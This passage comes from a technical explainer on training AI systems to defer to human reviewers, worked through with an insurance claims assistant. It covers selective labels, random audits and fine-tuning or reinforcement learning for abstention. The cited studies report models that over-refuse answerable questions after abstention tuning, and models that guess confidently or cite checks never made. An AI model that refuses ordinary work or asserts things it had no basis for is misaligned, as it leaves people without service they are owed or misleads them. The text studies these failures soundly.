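The cases that take longest to settle are also the ones where a wrong decision costs least. A level at 82%, for example, would stay escalated for the whole ten weeks, but the insurer would lose only $2,000, or $1 on each of 2,000 claims.

Saketos and colleagues prove that the regret of their rule grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries if the accuracy at each level is clearly above or below the threshold. In the worst case, it grows roughly with the square root of that number. They also prove that no other rule can do much better in either case.

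They then tested the rule with three small Qwen models on questions from two mathematics datasets and one medical dataset. This gave nine settings, each with 100 runs of 100,000 queries. For comparison, they ran a greedy version, identical except that it uses the observed accuracy in place of the lower bound. In all nine settings, the greedy runs that escalated less had higher regret, with correlations between −0.95 and −0.85.

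With the smallest model on NuminaMath, one of the mathematics datasets, greedy runs escalated between 15% and 31% of queries, and their regret ranged from 11 to 10,658. All the runs used the same model and question pool, so the difference was due to chance, including which labels arrived early. Regret averaged 1,141 for the greedy runs and 299 for the lower-bound rule, although the luckiest greedy run did much better than the rule's average. An operator with one deployment can't tell whether its greedy run is a lucky one, because it no longer receives the labels that would show this.

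Greedy runs also don't improve with time. When the number of queries rose from 10,000 to 100,000, greedy regret grew about tenfold, while the lower-bound rule's regret grew by a factor of 1.6 to 4.4.

In the same NuminaMath setting, a rule that took the score at face value without learning had a regret of only 102, because the score happened to be nearly calibrated. On the medical questions, the score carried little information, and for the two larger models the same rule had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best learning rule. An operator who has just retrained a model doesn't know which situation applies.

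In a system that is meant to improve, a better model produces less evidence about itself. Halfway through the runs on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the lower-bound rule had collected 9,901 labels for a weaker model and 2,649 for a stronger one. Because it had less evidence about the stronger model, it kept escalating some queries unnecessarily. Higher review fees also slow learning. In a separate test with a penalty of 2 for a wrong answer, raising the review fee from 0 to 1 cut the share of queries escalated from 49% to 19% and raised regret from 72 to 432.

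The lower bound protects against bad luck at the start, but not against later change. Once the bound for a level passes the threshold, labels from that level stop, just as they do under the greedy rule. This is harmless if the model stays the same, as Saketos and colleagues assume. But if the insurer retrains the assistant and its accuracy at that level falls from 90% to 70%, the assistant will keep answering on the basis of the old labels, because there are no new ones to reveal the drop.

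### Reviewing a case for what it teaches

A review corrects one answer, and its label can also improve many later ones. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, show what happens when a system considers only the first benefit. They study a social platform that decides whether to keep each new post, whether to send it to reviewers, and which waiting post the reviewers see next. Reviewers' time is scarce. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month in 2023 and had about 15,000 reviewers, or one for every four million monthly posts.

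A common way to learn under such limits is *optimism*, which assigns each type of post the largest benefit from review that the data still allow. A type with few labels has a wide range of possible benefits, so its assigned benefit is high, and the system sends its posts to review and learns more about them. Lykouris and Weng prove that this can fail completely. In their example, half of all text posts and 95% of videos are harmful. Text posts stay up longer, so a mistake about one of them does more damage, and the system lets more of them queue. Reviewers always take the next post from the longest queue.

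In the simulation, text posts stay up for 10,000 periods and videos for 1,000, so the video queue can never hold more than 8 posts, while the text queue stays at around 36 or above. As a result, reviewers never reach a video. Without video labels, the system's estimate of their harmfulness stays at zero, and it keeps them by default. About 38,000 videos arrive during the run, and about 36,000 of them are harmful and stay up. Each decision to review a text post was reasonable on its own, because more was at stake in that post than in any single video.

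The paper's fix is a second, *label-driven* queue. A post qualifies if it is still unclear whether posts of its type are harmful on average, meaning that the confidence interval extends beyond a small margin on both sides of zero. The queue holds at most one post at a time, and reviewers take that post first. In the simulation, this was enough for the system to learn early that videos are mostly harmful. By the paper's formula, this takes roughly 90 video labels, out of the about 50,000 reviews that the run allows.

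The second queue helps most when videos stay up for an intermediate length of time. Each video then matters too little on its own to be sent to a reviewer, but there are enough of them to matter together. If videos disappear quickly, misjudging them does little damage. If they stay up nearly as long as text posts, the ordinary queue starts to include them and the problem goes away.

The rule can also use up reviews on questions that have no answer. Text posts in the simulation are harmful exactly half the time, so their average is zero and they qualify for the label-driven queue throughout the run. The margin should eventually exclude them, but at the simulation's setting that would take well over a million labels.

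The insurer's equivalent would be to review a few claims of any type on which the assistant's accuracy might plausibly be above or below 80%, whatever their scores. Suppose the company starts selling travel insurance and the assistant gives every travel claim a score of 0.90. The ordinary threshold would send none of these claims to a reviewer. A label-driven rule would move them to the front of the queue one at a time until the insurer knew whether the assistant could handle them.

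Researchers have long studied how to choose which cases to label, under the name *active learning*. Réveillard and colleagues cite CAL, a 1994 algorithm that keeps every classifier that fits the labels so far and asks for a case's label only when those classifiers disagree on it. Lykouris and Weng also prefer targeted reviews. They criticise setting aside a fixed share of reviewers' time for labelling, because it can't adapt to busy and quiet periods.

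A targeted method selects cases only where it can detect uncertainty. The exclusion clause that the assistant misreads affects 50 claims a week, all with scores of 0.97. If those claims belong to a large category in which the assistant is usually right, the category's average is well above 80% and the label-driven queue leaves it out. CAL would also miss the claims if every classifier that fits the log misreads the clause in the same way. Finding that error requires reviewing some claims chosen at random.

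### When labels come from accepted cases

Much of the research on missing labels concerns lending. A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only after accepting them, so labels come from the cases the model scores highly, whereas in deferral they come from the cases it scores poorly.

| | Deferral | Lending |
|---|---|---|
| A label arrives when the model | escalates a case | accepts an applicant |
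| The mistake that lasts | answering cases it gets wrong | rejecting people who would repay |
| The mistake that corrects itself | escalating cases it would get right | accepting people who default |
| The cost of a random check | a reviewer's time | possibly an unpaid loan |

Valdrighi and colleagues also study lending, but they account for how the population reacts to the model. For example, people's scores may fall after they are refused credit. Research on this effect, called *performative prediction*, looks for a *stable* model, which would stay the same if the lender retrained it on the data that result from using it. If the lender sees every label and the population doesn't react too strongly, repeated retraining leads to the stable model.

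That guarantee no longer holds when the only labels come from accepted applicants. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that a single round of retraining can then end arbitrarily far from the stable model. Their proof is the earlier example of the lender with two kinds of applicant. Those applicants don't react to the model, so the missing labels alone cause the failure.

The proposition shows what can happen in a constructed case, and the paper's lending simulation gives a better idea of what is likely. The simulation ran for 400 rounds of 100,000 applicants each. Retraining on accepted applicants gave a worse model than retraining on everyone. Pooling the accepted applicants from the last three rounds made almost no difference, because a similar threshold had excluded similar people each time. A *doubly robust* estimator, which predicts the missing labels and then corrects the predictions with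 weighted errors from the labelled cases, did worst and diverged. This estimator relies on overlap, which a fixed threshold breaks.

The method that worked limits how far the repayment rate of rejected applicants can differ from that of similar accepted ones. This narrowed the possible repayment rates from anywhere between 0 and 1 to a range about 0.1 wide. But the lender needs to know how quickly repayment rates change between similar people, and can't learn this from accepted applicants alone. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore estimated it from 2,000 applicants accepted at random. The estimate was nearly twice the true value, partly because it was designed to err on the high side, but using it barely increased the final model's loss.

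The same reasoning applies to part of the insurer's problem. Claims that score 0.81 are probably much like claims that score 0.79, so the log contains some evidence about them, but it contains very little about claims that score 0.97.

Whether a decision-maker should ever stop collecting labels depends on how much weight it gives to future outcomes. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) considers a lender whose applicants all have the same fixed but unknown repayment rate. The lender earns nothing and learns nothing when it rejects an applicant. If it discounts future profits, its best policy is to be lenient at first, when each label is most informative, and to become stricter as labels accumulate. It stops accepting applicants if its estimate of the repayment rate falls so low that the expected value of learning more no longer covers the cost. The estimate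 then never changes, even if it is wrong. If the lender instead maximizes average profit over an unlimited future, it should always give every applicant some chance of acceptance, because any finite cost of learning becomes negligible.

Wei also cites Kilbertus and colleagues, who show that a fixed threshold may prevent every later policy from reaching the best result, while a policy with some randomness lets the lender find it.

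An insurer should never stop checking entirely, because the assistant's accuracy can change every time the insurer retrains it. On Wei's first result, an insurer could eventually stop because it discounts the future, but that result assumes a fixed error rate. Its timing still applies, so the insurer should check most heavily just after retraining, when the old labels are least informative, and then reduce the rate.

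### Auditing a random sample

The simplest check is an *audit sample*, in which the insurer has a person review a random selection of the answered claims each week. Suppose it audits 160 of the 8,000, or 2%. If the assistant is right on 95% of the 8,000, reviewers will find about 152 right answers and 8 wrong ones.

Each audited claim had a 1 in 50 chance of selection, so it counts as 50 claims. Each of the 2,000 escalated claims was certain to get a review, so it counts as one, and the assistant's unsent answers were right on 1,200 of those. The estimated accuracy over all claims is

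(1,200 × 1 + 152 × 50) / 10,000 = 8,800 / 10,000 = 88%.

The estimate from the escalation log alone was 60%, and the audits correct it with 160 extra reviews. The weighting that fails under a fixed threshold works here because every claim now has at least a 2% chance of being labeled. The insurer also knows that chance exactly because it set it, so it doesn't need an estimate like the one used in the lending simulation.

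The estimate is noisy because each error found or missed changes it by 50 claims. The number of errors in a sample of this size typically varies by about 2.8 from week to week, so the estimated total of 400 wrong answers varies by about 138. The 95% range for overall accuracy is 88% plus or minus 2.7 points. The insurer can measure selective risk only through these audits, and a sample with 8 errors is consistent with a selective risk of about 2.5% to 9.5%. That range includes the 8.9% that the assistant would reach if retraining had only made it less cautious, so one week of audits may not be enough to detect such a change.

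Audits can also find errors that the model makes with high confidence. A 2% audit will catch, on average, one of the 50 wrongly refused claims that score 0.97 each week. The chance of finding at least one is 64% in any week and 98% over four weeks. Somebody still has to notice that the four or so cases found in a month have the same cause. Audits are close to useless for rare cases. If a kind of claim turns up once in 50,000 and the assistant answers it with confidence, a 2% audit will include one about every 250 weeks.

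Auditing doubtful claims more often makes the estimate more precise. Suppose scores separate the answered claims into the two groups described earlier, 7,000 with 97.5% accuracy and 1,000 with 77.5%. The best split of 160 audits is then about 116 from the larger group, each counting as 60 claims, and 44 from the smaller, each counting as 23. This reduces the typical error in the estimated total from 138 to 119, about as much as adding 50 audits while auditing all claims at the same rate.

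Auditing too few of the safer claims makes the error estimate unreliable. If the insurer audited only 14 of the 7,000 safer claims, each audited claim would represent 500. The group contains 175 errors, but in 70% of weeks the sample would include none of them and the estimate for the group would be zero. In the other weeks, the estimate would be 500 or more.

The same noise is a problem when training with the weights. The 2,000 escalated and 160 audited claims, once weighted, have the right mix on average. But the 160 audited claims carry 80% of the total weight, and by a standard formula the whole set is only as informative as about 250 equally weighted claims. A few odd or mislabelled audit cases could noticeably change the model. The insurer can cap the weights, which brings back some of the bias, or collect audits over several months before training on them. The insurer may do better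 to use the audit sample mainly for measurement.

### What checking costs

At $10 each, 160 audits cost $1,600 a week, which adds 8% to the review bill. If reviewers check the claims before the answers go out, they also prevent about 8 errors, worth $400, so the net cost is $1,200. But 160 policyholders then wait longer for an answer that is usually right. Auditing afterwards avoids the delay, but the insurer has to reopen any claim it got wrong. A retrained assistant that had become less cautious without becoming more competent would cost $17,500 a week more than one that had really improved, so catching that failure one week sooner would pay for more than three months of audits at $1,200 a week.

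Random checks carry little risk here because they move cases from the model to a person. Letting the model answer some doubtful cases at random is much harder to justify. If the assistant answered 100 of its 2,000 doubtful claims each week, it would get about 40 wrong. The insurer would also learn little from this, since the log already holds the assistant's unsent answer beside the reviewer's.

Such an experiment would be informative in systems where the result appears only after the answer goes out. A support desk may want to know whether a drafted reply would have solved the customer's problem, and a reviewer can only guess. If a bad reply merely leads to a second message, sending a few at random may be reasonable. Doing the same with a doubtful reading of a chest X-ray would not be acceptable, because the patient would suffer from an error and may never find out that chance decided who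 read the image. The hospital can instead run the model silently on cases that doctors read anyway, and do without whatever it could learn only by acting on the model's answers.

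## Fine-tuning on resolved cases without teaching the model to guess

The insurer can *fine-tune* the assistant on resolved claims, which means continuing its training on a small set of new examples. Each example pairs a claim file with the reviewer's decision and doesn't record that the assistant deferred. A week's 2,000 examples therefore all show the assistant answering where it used to defer. This follows from how the insurer builds the log. How much damage it does is less obvious, and depends partly on how the assistant defers.

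Some models can output "escalate" instead of a decision. Fine-tuning usually minimises −ln p for each example, where p is the probability the model gives the recorded answer. Any probability left on "escalate" lowers p, so training removes it. If 70 of 100 burst-pipe claims with similar files turned out to be covered, the loss is lowest when the model puts 70% on "covered", 30% on "not covered" and nothing on "escalate".

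If the assistant defers whenever its confidence score is below a threshold, as in the claims example, the same outcome does no harm. The assistant would answer "covered" with a confidence of 0.70, below the 0.80 threshold, so the claim would still go to a reviewer. But 70% is the best the model can do only if it can't tell the 100 claims apart. A large model usually can, by a name or a date, and after enough passes over the data it will have memorised each decision. Its confidence on the training claims then approaches 1, and it may be nearly as confident about the next burst-pipe claim.

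### New facts can damage old ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran the experiment that much of the later work builds on. They turned facts from Wikidata, a public database, into short questions for Google's PaLM 2-S, which had to answer from memory. To test what the model already knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples and collected 17 answers per set. They counted a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, as happened with 36% of them. For another 24%, the model's most likely answer was right with every set of examples, and the rest fell in between.

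They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size but with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions that none of the sets contained. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on the test questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes over the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and only a few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, removing the unknown facts from the training set barely changed accuracy, but accuracy fell as the model went on to learn them. When half the facts in the training set were unknown, accuracy was 43.0% if training stopped near the peak and 38.8% after 50 passes, by which time the model had learned every example.

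A simple formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy across these runs:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k and u are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. Learning unknown facts equal to a tenth of the set is therefore associated with a drop of about 0.8 points. The drop was about 0.3 points on types of question that were not in the training set, so training on the locations of obscure places can slightly worsen answers about who founded a company.

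Results were much worse than these averages suggest when the training set held only unknown facts. The model still got 95.6% of its best-known facts right if training stopped early, but 55.8% after 50 passes.

Training on facts the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong gave the highest accuracy, 43.6%, against 40.5% for facts it always got right. The insurer could sort its resolved claims similarly by running the assistant several times on each file. The claims on which the assistant sometimes, but not always, reaches the reviewer's decision are probably the safest to train on.

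Later work mostly confirms the effect but disagrees about its cause. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reproduces it. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) rebuilds the experiment using only the facts the model knows best and those it doesn't know, and interprets the result as forgetting. Gekhman and colleagues think it more likely that the model learns to give answers it has no basis for. The cause matters to the insurer because training on old claims again should help against forgetting, while a habit of guessing calls for examples of deferral.

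In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and major, and taught a small Qwen model the facts about 2,000 of them. They then fine-tuned it on questions about these people, using the other 1,000 as new facts. When all the training examples for one attribute were new, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, even for people the model already knew. Accuracy fell much more gradually when the training set kept some familiar examples of that attribute. Whether every example of an attribute was new mattered more than the overall share of new facts.

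An insurer's first batch of electric-scooter claims would be wholly new in this sense. The damage might also spread to other kinds of claims, since claim forms share a lot of wording. Dang and colleagues found that such damage spread more through shared wording than through shared meaning. After they trained their model on new facts in one reasoning task, accuracy fell by 16.6% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning in different words.

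Their remedy was to put familiar facts at the end of training. They tested it in a deliberately bad case, where all the earlier training data was new. Ending with familiar facts, which made up 20% of the data, brought accuracy close to that of a model trained only on familiar ones. Accuracy was lower when the same examples were shuffled. Even 5% at the end improved accuracy, including on kinds of fact that the familiar examples did not cover, which suggests that the loss of accuracy involves more than forgetting particular facts. The insurer already has suitable material, because the 160 claims it audits each week are mostly familiar and have checked answers. Placed after 2,000 resolved claims, one week's audited claims would make up 7% of the training data.

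These experiments mostly used small or old models and tested recall from memory, whereas a claims assistant mostly applies rules to a file it is given. Training on a claim under a new policy form may do little of this damage if the form's text is in the file. The worrying claims are those whose answer came from outside the file. The main experiments also gave the models no way to decline, so they show that wrong answers became more common but do not measure whether the models deferred less.

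### What the model falls back on

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied how a fine-tuned model responds to questions it can't answer. They reasoned that a model struggles to learn the right answer to each unfamiliar training example, but can still reduce its loss by learning which responses are common among those examples. The best blind guess, one that ignores the question, is the single distribution of responses with the lowest total loss over the unfamiliar examples, which in ordinary fine-tuning is how often each response occurs among them. They predicted that the model would fall back on this guess when asked an unfamiliar question after training.

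In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on two versions of a training set of multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In the first version, the correct answers were spread evenly across the four options. In the second, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both resulting models favoured the right answer on familiar questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions drifted towards an even spread and the second's towards half B and half C.

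Their experiment on trivia questions is closer to deferral. It used three versions of the same training set:

- With the true answer on every example, the model gave more and more wrong answers as questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" on the unfamiliar examples, it increasingly said "I don't know" instead.
- With the same number of "I don't know" labels placed at random, it said "I don't know" about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

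So the deferrals have to be on claims that are unfamiliar to the assistant, and spreading them over the training set isn't enough. Kang and colleagues found a similar fallback under reinforcement learning, where the rewards determine what the fallback is.

An escalation log contains many unfamiliar claims, all with answers, so it most resembles the version with true answers throughout. Suppose reviewers approve 90% of the claims that the assistant finds unfamiliar. The best blind guess is then "covered" with a confidence of 0.90. The assistant may give that response to the first scooter claim, and since 0.90 is above the threshold, the insurer pays without review, even though the 0.90 comes entirely from other kinds of claim. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because Kang and colleagues tested on questions from the same source as the training data and did not try a new kind of question.

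Changing a few fine-tuning labels may be enough to shift how often a model declines questions it can't answer. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote the responses in 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples for four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They chose the examples that a statistical estimate linked most strongly to abstention. Replacing the responses with "I can't answer this" made the models decline more unanswerable questions, and replacing them with attempted answers made them decline fewer. Rewriting randomly chosen examples had a much weaker effect.

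Luo and colleagues also tried deleting the same examples or doubling their weight, but neither change reliably moved abstention in the expected direction. Deletion is the easiest way to handle a troublesome claim, and Gekhman and colleagues found that leaving out unknown facts prevents much of the later loss of accuracy. But a training set without those claims still has no examples of deferral, and Luo and colleagues' results give little reason to expect deletion alone to restore it.

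### When the reviewer knew something the file does not contain

Reviewers settled the 100 burst-pipe claims by phoning to ask whether the house was occupied, which the files don't show. If the assistant says "covered" every time, it matches the reviewers on 70 claims, and training rewards it for doing so. The 30 errors cost $1,500, while having people review all 100 claims costs $1,000.

Research on *distillation*, in which a student model learns from a teacher's outputs, deals with the same problem when the teacher has information the student lacks. *PAST* (2026) proves that even a perfect teacher may teach the student nothing. For example, suppose a student writes ten random digits, each 0 or 1, and succeeds only if all ten are the same, which happens once in 512 tries. The teacher sees the last digit of one of the student's attempts and repeats it ten times, so it always succeeds. The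 student can't see that digit in advance, so from its position the teacher's next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The student already chooses digits with those odds, so training on the teacher's outputs changes nothing.

That student is at least not harmed, but *DOPD* (2026) warns that a student may instead learn to imitate a better-informed teacher's outcomes without acquiring the ability behind them. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this research, borrows a useful test from robotics. Extra information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it will see in use, and harmful if the student has to presuppose or memorise it.

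The same test applies to reviewers. If a reviewer looked up whether a house stands on a flood plain, and the postcode is in the file, the assistant could learn the connection between postcode and flood plain. It can't learn from any file what the policyholder said on the phone.

The ECG study by Schubert and colleagues shows that a model can predict poorly when one label mixes cases that the input can reveal with cases that it can't. The team trained models on single conditions and another on a broad label, acute coronary syndrome, which covers heart attacks and unstable angina. Of the training patients with the broad label, 70% had unstable angina. Among untested patients, the broad model predicted later cardiac events little better than chance, with a score of 0.517, compared with about 0.7 for the models trained on types of heart attack alone. The broad model gave high scores to two quite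 different groups, patients whose ECGs showed signs of a heart attack and patients whose ECGs resembled those of people doctors had tested for other reasons. As a result, the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring patients both had high rates of cardiac events.

In their simulation, neither undetectable cases alone nor selective testing alone reversed the ranking. When doctors chose whom to test largely on information outside the ECG, the ranking of untested patients fell below chance once undetectable cases made up about 35% to 40% of the positives. A model trained only on the detectable cases stayed above chance throughout.

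This is a reason for the insurer to split "covered" into smaller questions. The file may well show whether and when a pipe burst, but the insurer can learn whether someone was living in the house only from the phone call. An assistant trained on the pipe question can learn something useful from each of the 100 files.

### What to record as the right response

Suppose a reviewer phones about one burst pipe, learns that the house was occupied, and approves the claim. The insurer can turn this case into training data in at least four ways.

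| Target | Training example | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | The file, with the response "covered" | Needs no extra work, and teaches new kinds of claim when the file settles them | Rewards a guess when the file does not settle the claim |
| The answer with the missing fact | The file plus "house occupied", with the response "covered" | Teaches the rule that the reviewer applied | Has no example of what to do when the fact is missing |
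| Deferral | The file, with the response "escalate: occupancy not recorded" | Keeps deferral in the training data | Teaches nothing about coverage, and may spread to claims the assistant could answer |
| A mix | Both versions of the file, among claims with ordinary answers | Teaches the rule and when it cannot be applied | Somebody has to sort the claims and choose the proportions |

Training on the answer alone is a sensible default for claims that the reviewer settled from the file. For claims that the file can't settle, a milder option is to use softer targets, which spread the probability over several responses, if the fine-tuning software allows it. *PRISM* (2026) mentions methods that do this. Each burst-pipe claim could have a target of 70% "covered" and 30% "not covered", so memorising single decisions would no longer reduce the loss. This suits an assistant with a confidence threshold.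 If the assistant instead writes "escalate" as an output, these targets still give that output no probability.

The missing fact has to go into the input, and adding it works best if the assistant can obtain that kind of fact in future cases, for example by asking the policyholder. If the insurer instead trains the assistant to respond "covered, because the house was occupied" without that fact in the input, the assistant learns to state something it had no way of knowing. The next policyholder might then get a decision that cites an occupancy check nobody made.

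The best direct evidence for using deferral as a training target comes from Gekhman and colleagues, who replaced the answers to all the training facts the model didn't know with "I don't know". These facts made up half the training set. The figures below are for 100 test questions, with training stopped near its best point.

| Response to unknown training facts | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
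| True answer | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |

The relabelled model gave about 7 fewer right answers and about 35 fewer wrong ones. At the insurer's prices, using the deferrals as targets instead of the true answers would cut the cost of 100 questions from $2,850 to about $1,530. Accuracy on the questions the model answered was 61.8% and had not changed after 50 passes, so the late damage had largely gone.

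### Choosing which claims to label as deferrals

A common method, *R-Tuning*, tests the original model on each training question, keeps the true answer where the model was right, and substitutes "I don't know" where it was wrong. This would fail on the burst-pipe claims. If the assistant always guesses "covered", the 70 claims it gets right keep "covered" as their target, and the 30 it gets wrong change to "escalate". Because the files are alike, these targets conflict, and the most likely response after training is still "covered".

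An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, address this kind of noise by training a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to predict whether it will answer correctly. They then fine-tune only on the 25% of questions furthest from the classifier's boundary. They score models out of 100 on how well each answers questions the original model knew and declines those it didn't. For Llama 3 8B, the best version of this method scored 77.1 on trivia questions, against 74.4 for R-Tuning, and 68.3 against 63.5 on science questions from outside the training data. The gains are modest, and discarding three-quarters of the data is easier with a large public dataset than with a log that cost $10 a label.

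The insurer's reviewers know whether the file was sufficient, which is information these studies lacked. The insurer can therefore label the burst-pipe claims as deferrals, even if the assistant guessed right. These labels stay valid as long as the claim form stays the same.

A deferral label should be temporary if the file does settle the claim. If the log contains only one claim for storm damage to a houseboat, training on its answer is unlikely to teach the assistant the rules for houseboats. But by the reasoning of Kang and colleagues, it would help determine how the assistant responds to unfamiliar claims in general. It may be better to label the claim as a deferral until there are enough houseboat claims to learn from, and then relabel them all with their answers. If nobody relabels them, the assistant will keep learning to escalate claims it could handle.

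### Models that defer too much

Training a model to defer on some cases can make it defer well beyond them. In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested models on 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. An archived copy of the game's wiki contained the answers to 700 of them, and the other 300 concerned content that the wiki documented only later. For each question, a search tool gave the model five passages from the archive. For those 300, the right response was to say that the answer was missing.

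Three of the models had been fine-tuned to abstain. One of them, Trust-Align 3B, correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for its base model, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Poor search results explain little of this, because the search tool found the passage with the answer in 91.0% of cases. If the claims assistant answered only 43.6% of the 8,000 claims it now handles, reviewers would get another 4,512 claims a week. Reviewing them would cost $45,120, more than twice the $20,000 that all the errors on those 8,000 claims currently cost.

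The other two models also abstained correctly more often and attempted fewer answerable questions. Thakur and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moved all three models along the existing trade-off between correct abstention and attempting answerable questions, without improving on it. A larger model, Gemma 4 31B, achieved a better balance with no such fine-tuning, abstaining correctly on 83.3% of the unanswerable questions and attempting 95.7% of the answerable ones.

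Over-abstention can be hard to notice in tests that resemble the training data. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) applied R-Tuning to Llama 3 8B using one dataset of fill-in-the-blank facts, then tested the model on that dataset and three others. The table gives the share of all questions the model answered correctly.

| Test questions | Before | After R-Tuning |
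|---|---|---|
| Fill-in-the-blank facts (same dataset as training) | 48.8% | 40.5% |
| Trivia | 68.4% | 26.3% |
| Search-engine queries | 37.1% | 10.8% |
| School science | 65.3% | 14.6% |

On the training dataset, the model lost a moderate number of right answers and became much better at abstaining. Testing on that dataset alone would have missed that it lost more than three-quarters of its right answers on the science questions. An and Xu's own method, which uses reinforcement learning, did much better on trivia, with 61.7%.

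A broader training set might also reduce the loss. An, Lou and colleagues applied R-Tuning to the same Llama model but trained it on trivia questions, which cover many subjects. On the science questions, the model scored 69.9 on their measure of how well it kept answering what it knew, compared with 32.1 in An and Xu's experiment. The two studies grade answers differently, so the training data can't explain the whole gap.

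Scores of this kind also give no credit when the tuned model correctly answers a question the original model got wrong. They count how often the tuned model answers questions the original got right and declines those the original got wrong. That is reasonable for abstention training, which isn't meant to teach new answers, but new correct answers are the insurer's main gain from retraining on resolved claims.

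Training on the escalation log alone makes the assistant more likely to defer too often, because the log contains so few easy claims. Suppose the assistant escalates 2,000 of a week's 10,000 claims, and reviewers settle 1,500 of those from the file but need outside information for the other 500. If the insurer labels those 500 as deferrals, deferral is the right response in 25% of the training examples. Across all 10,000 claims, it is the right response in 5%, assuming the assistant escalated every claim that needed outside information.

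The insurer can correct the proportion of deferrals by adding claims that the assistant answered, but it has checked the answers only for audited claims. Adding the 1,920 claims from twelve weeks of audits would lower the share of deferrals to about 13%. Adding the week's 8,000 answered claims would lower it to 5%, but would also add their 400 uncorrected errors.

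## Rewarding answers and rewarding deferral

The insurer can also use resolved claims for *reinforcement learning*, rather than training the assistant to imitate the reviewers' answers. The assistant tries each claim itself, a program scores its decision against the reviewer's, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Many of the studies below use a version that samples several responses to the same question and compares each score with the group's average. What the assistant learns about deferring depends on how many points it gets for escalating.

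### What each reward teaches

The simplest reward is 1 for matching the reviewer and 0 for anything else. If the assistant has a chance p of being right, answering scores p on average and escalating scores 0, so escalating never does better on average. Suppose the assistant tries a claim eight times, and is right five times, wrong twice and escalates once. The escalation scores below the average of 0.625, so training makes it less likely, as it does the wrong answers. If seven attempts are wrong and one is an escalation, all eight score 0 and training changes nothing. An escalation never scores above the group's average, so training never reinforces it.

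Now suppose a wrong answer scores −L and an escalation still scores 0. Answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only when

p > L / (1 + L).

With L = 4, this is the familiar threshold of 0.80. L comes from the insurer's costs, which are $0 for a right answer, $10 for a review and $50 for an error. Written as rewards, these are 0, −10 and −50. Adding 10 to each and dividing by 10 gives 1, 0 and −4, and neither step changes which choice is best.

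This reward also favours escalating the burst-pipe claims, where "covered" is right 70% of the time. Guessing "covered" scores 0.70 − 0.30 × 4 = −0.50, which is worse than escalating, and nobody has to label these claims as deferrals. But as with fine-tuning, guessing will again seem better than escalating if the assistant memorises the decisions.

An assistant that defers through a confidence threshold has no "escalate" response to lose, although this kind of training can still shift its scores.

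### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how the simple reward affects refusals. They trained four open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, all answerable. In every prompt, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know, but they gave no reward for that reply.

They then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions: word problems that people had made unanswerable, factual questions such as where all aliens are located, and competition problems that a language model had altered. After training, every model refused less often on every set. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of the word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The models rarely refused even at the start of training, when their average refusal rates were between 0 and about 20%.

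To repair this, the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. OpenAI's o3-mini produced these by deleting or blurring a key condition, adding an impossible one, referring to something the problem never mentions, or removing the question. Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged 87% of the alterations correct. On an unanswerable problem, "I don't know" scored 1 and any other response scored 0, while on an answerable one only the right answer scored 1. The table shows refusal rates after standard training and after training with the 10% mix.

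| Model | Word problems | Factual questions | Altered competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% |

Accuracy on answerable problems fell a little. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it was unchanged on one of five benchmarks and fell by 2 to 7 points on the others. The 7-point drop was on a set of 40 problems, so it amounts to about three problems.

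The smallest model barely recovered on mathematics and still lost 10 points on those 40 problems, though it learned to refuse about 90% of unanswerable questions when they made up 30% of its training data. An insurer can't assume that a proportion of unanswerable questions that works for one model will work for another.

### Why the mix restores refusal

Let u be the chance that a problem is unanswerable, as far as the model can tell, and p its chance of being right if there is an answer. Refusing earns u and answering earns (1 − u)p, so refusing pays when

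u > (1 − u)p.

In standard training every problem has an answer, so u is 0 and refusing never earns reward, however hard the problem. Once some problems are unanswerable, the model earns more reward by learning to recognise them. If it would solve a problem 85% of the time when the problem has an answer, it should refuse when the chance that the problem is unanswerable exceeds 46%. That threshold falls to 9% if it would solve the problem only 10% of the time.

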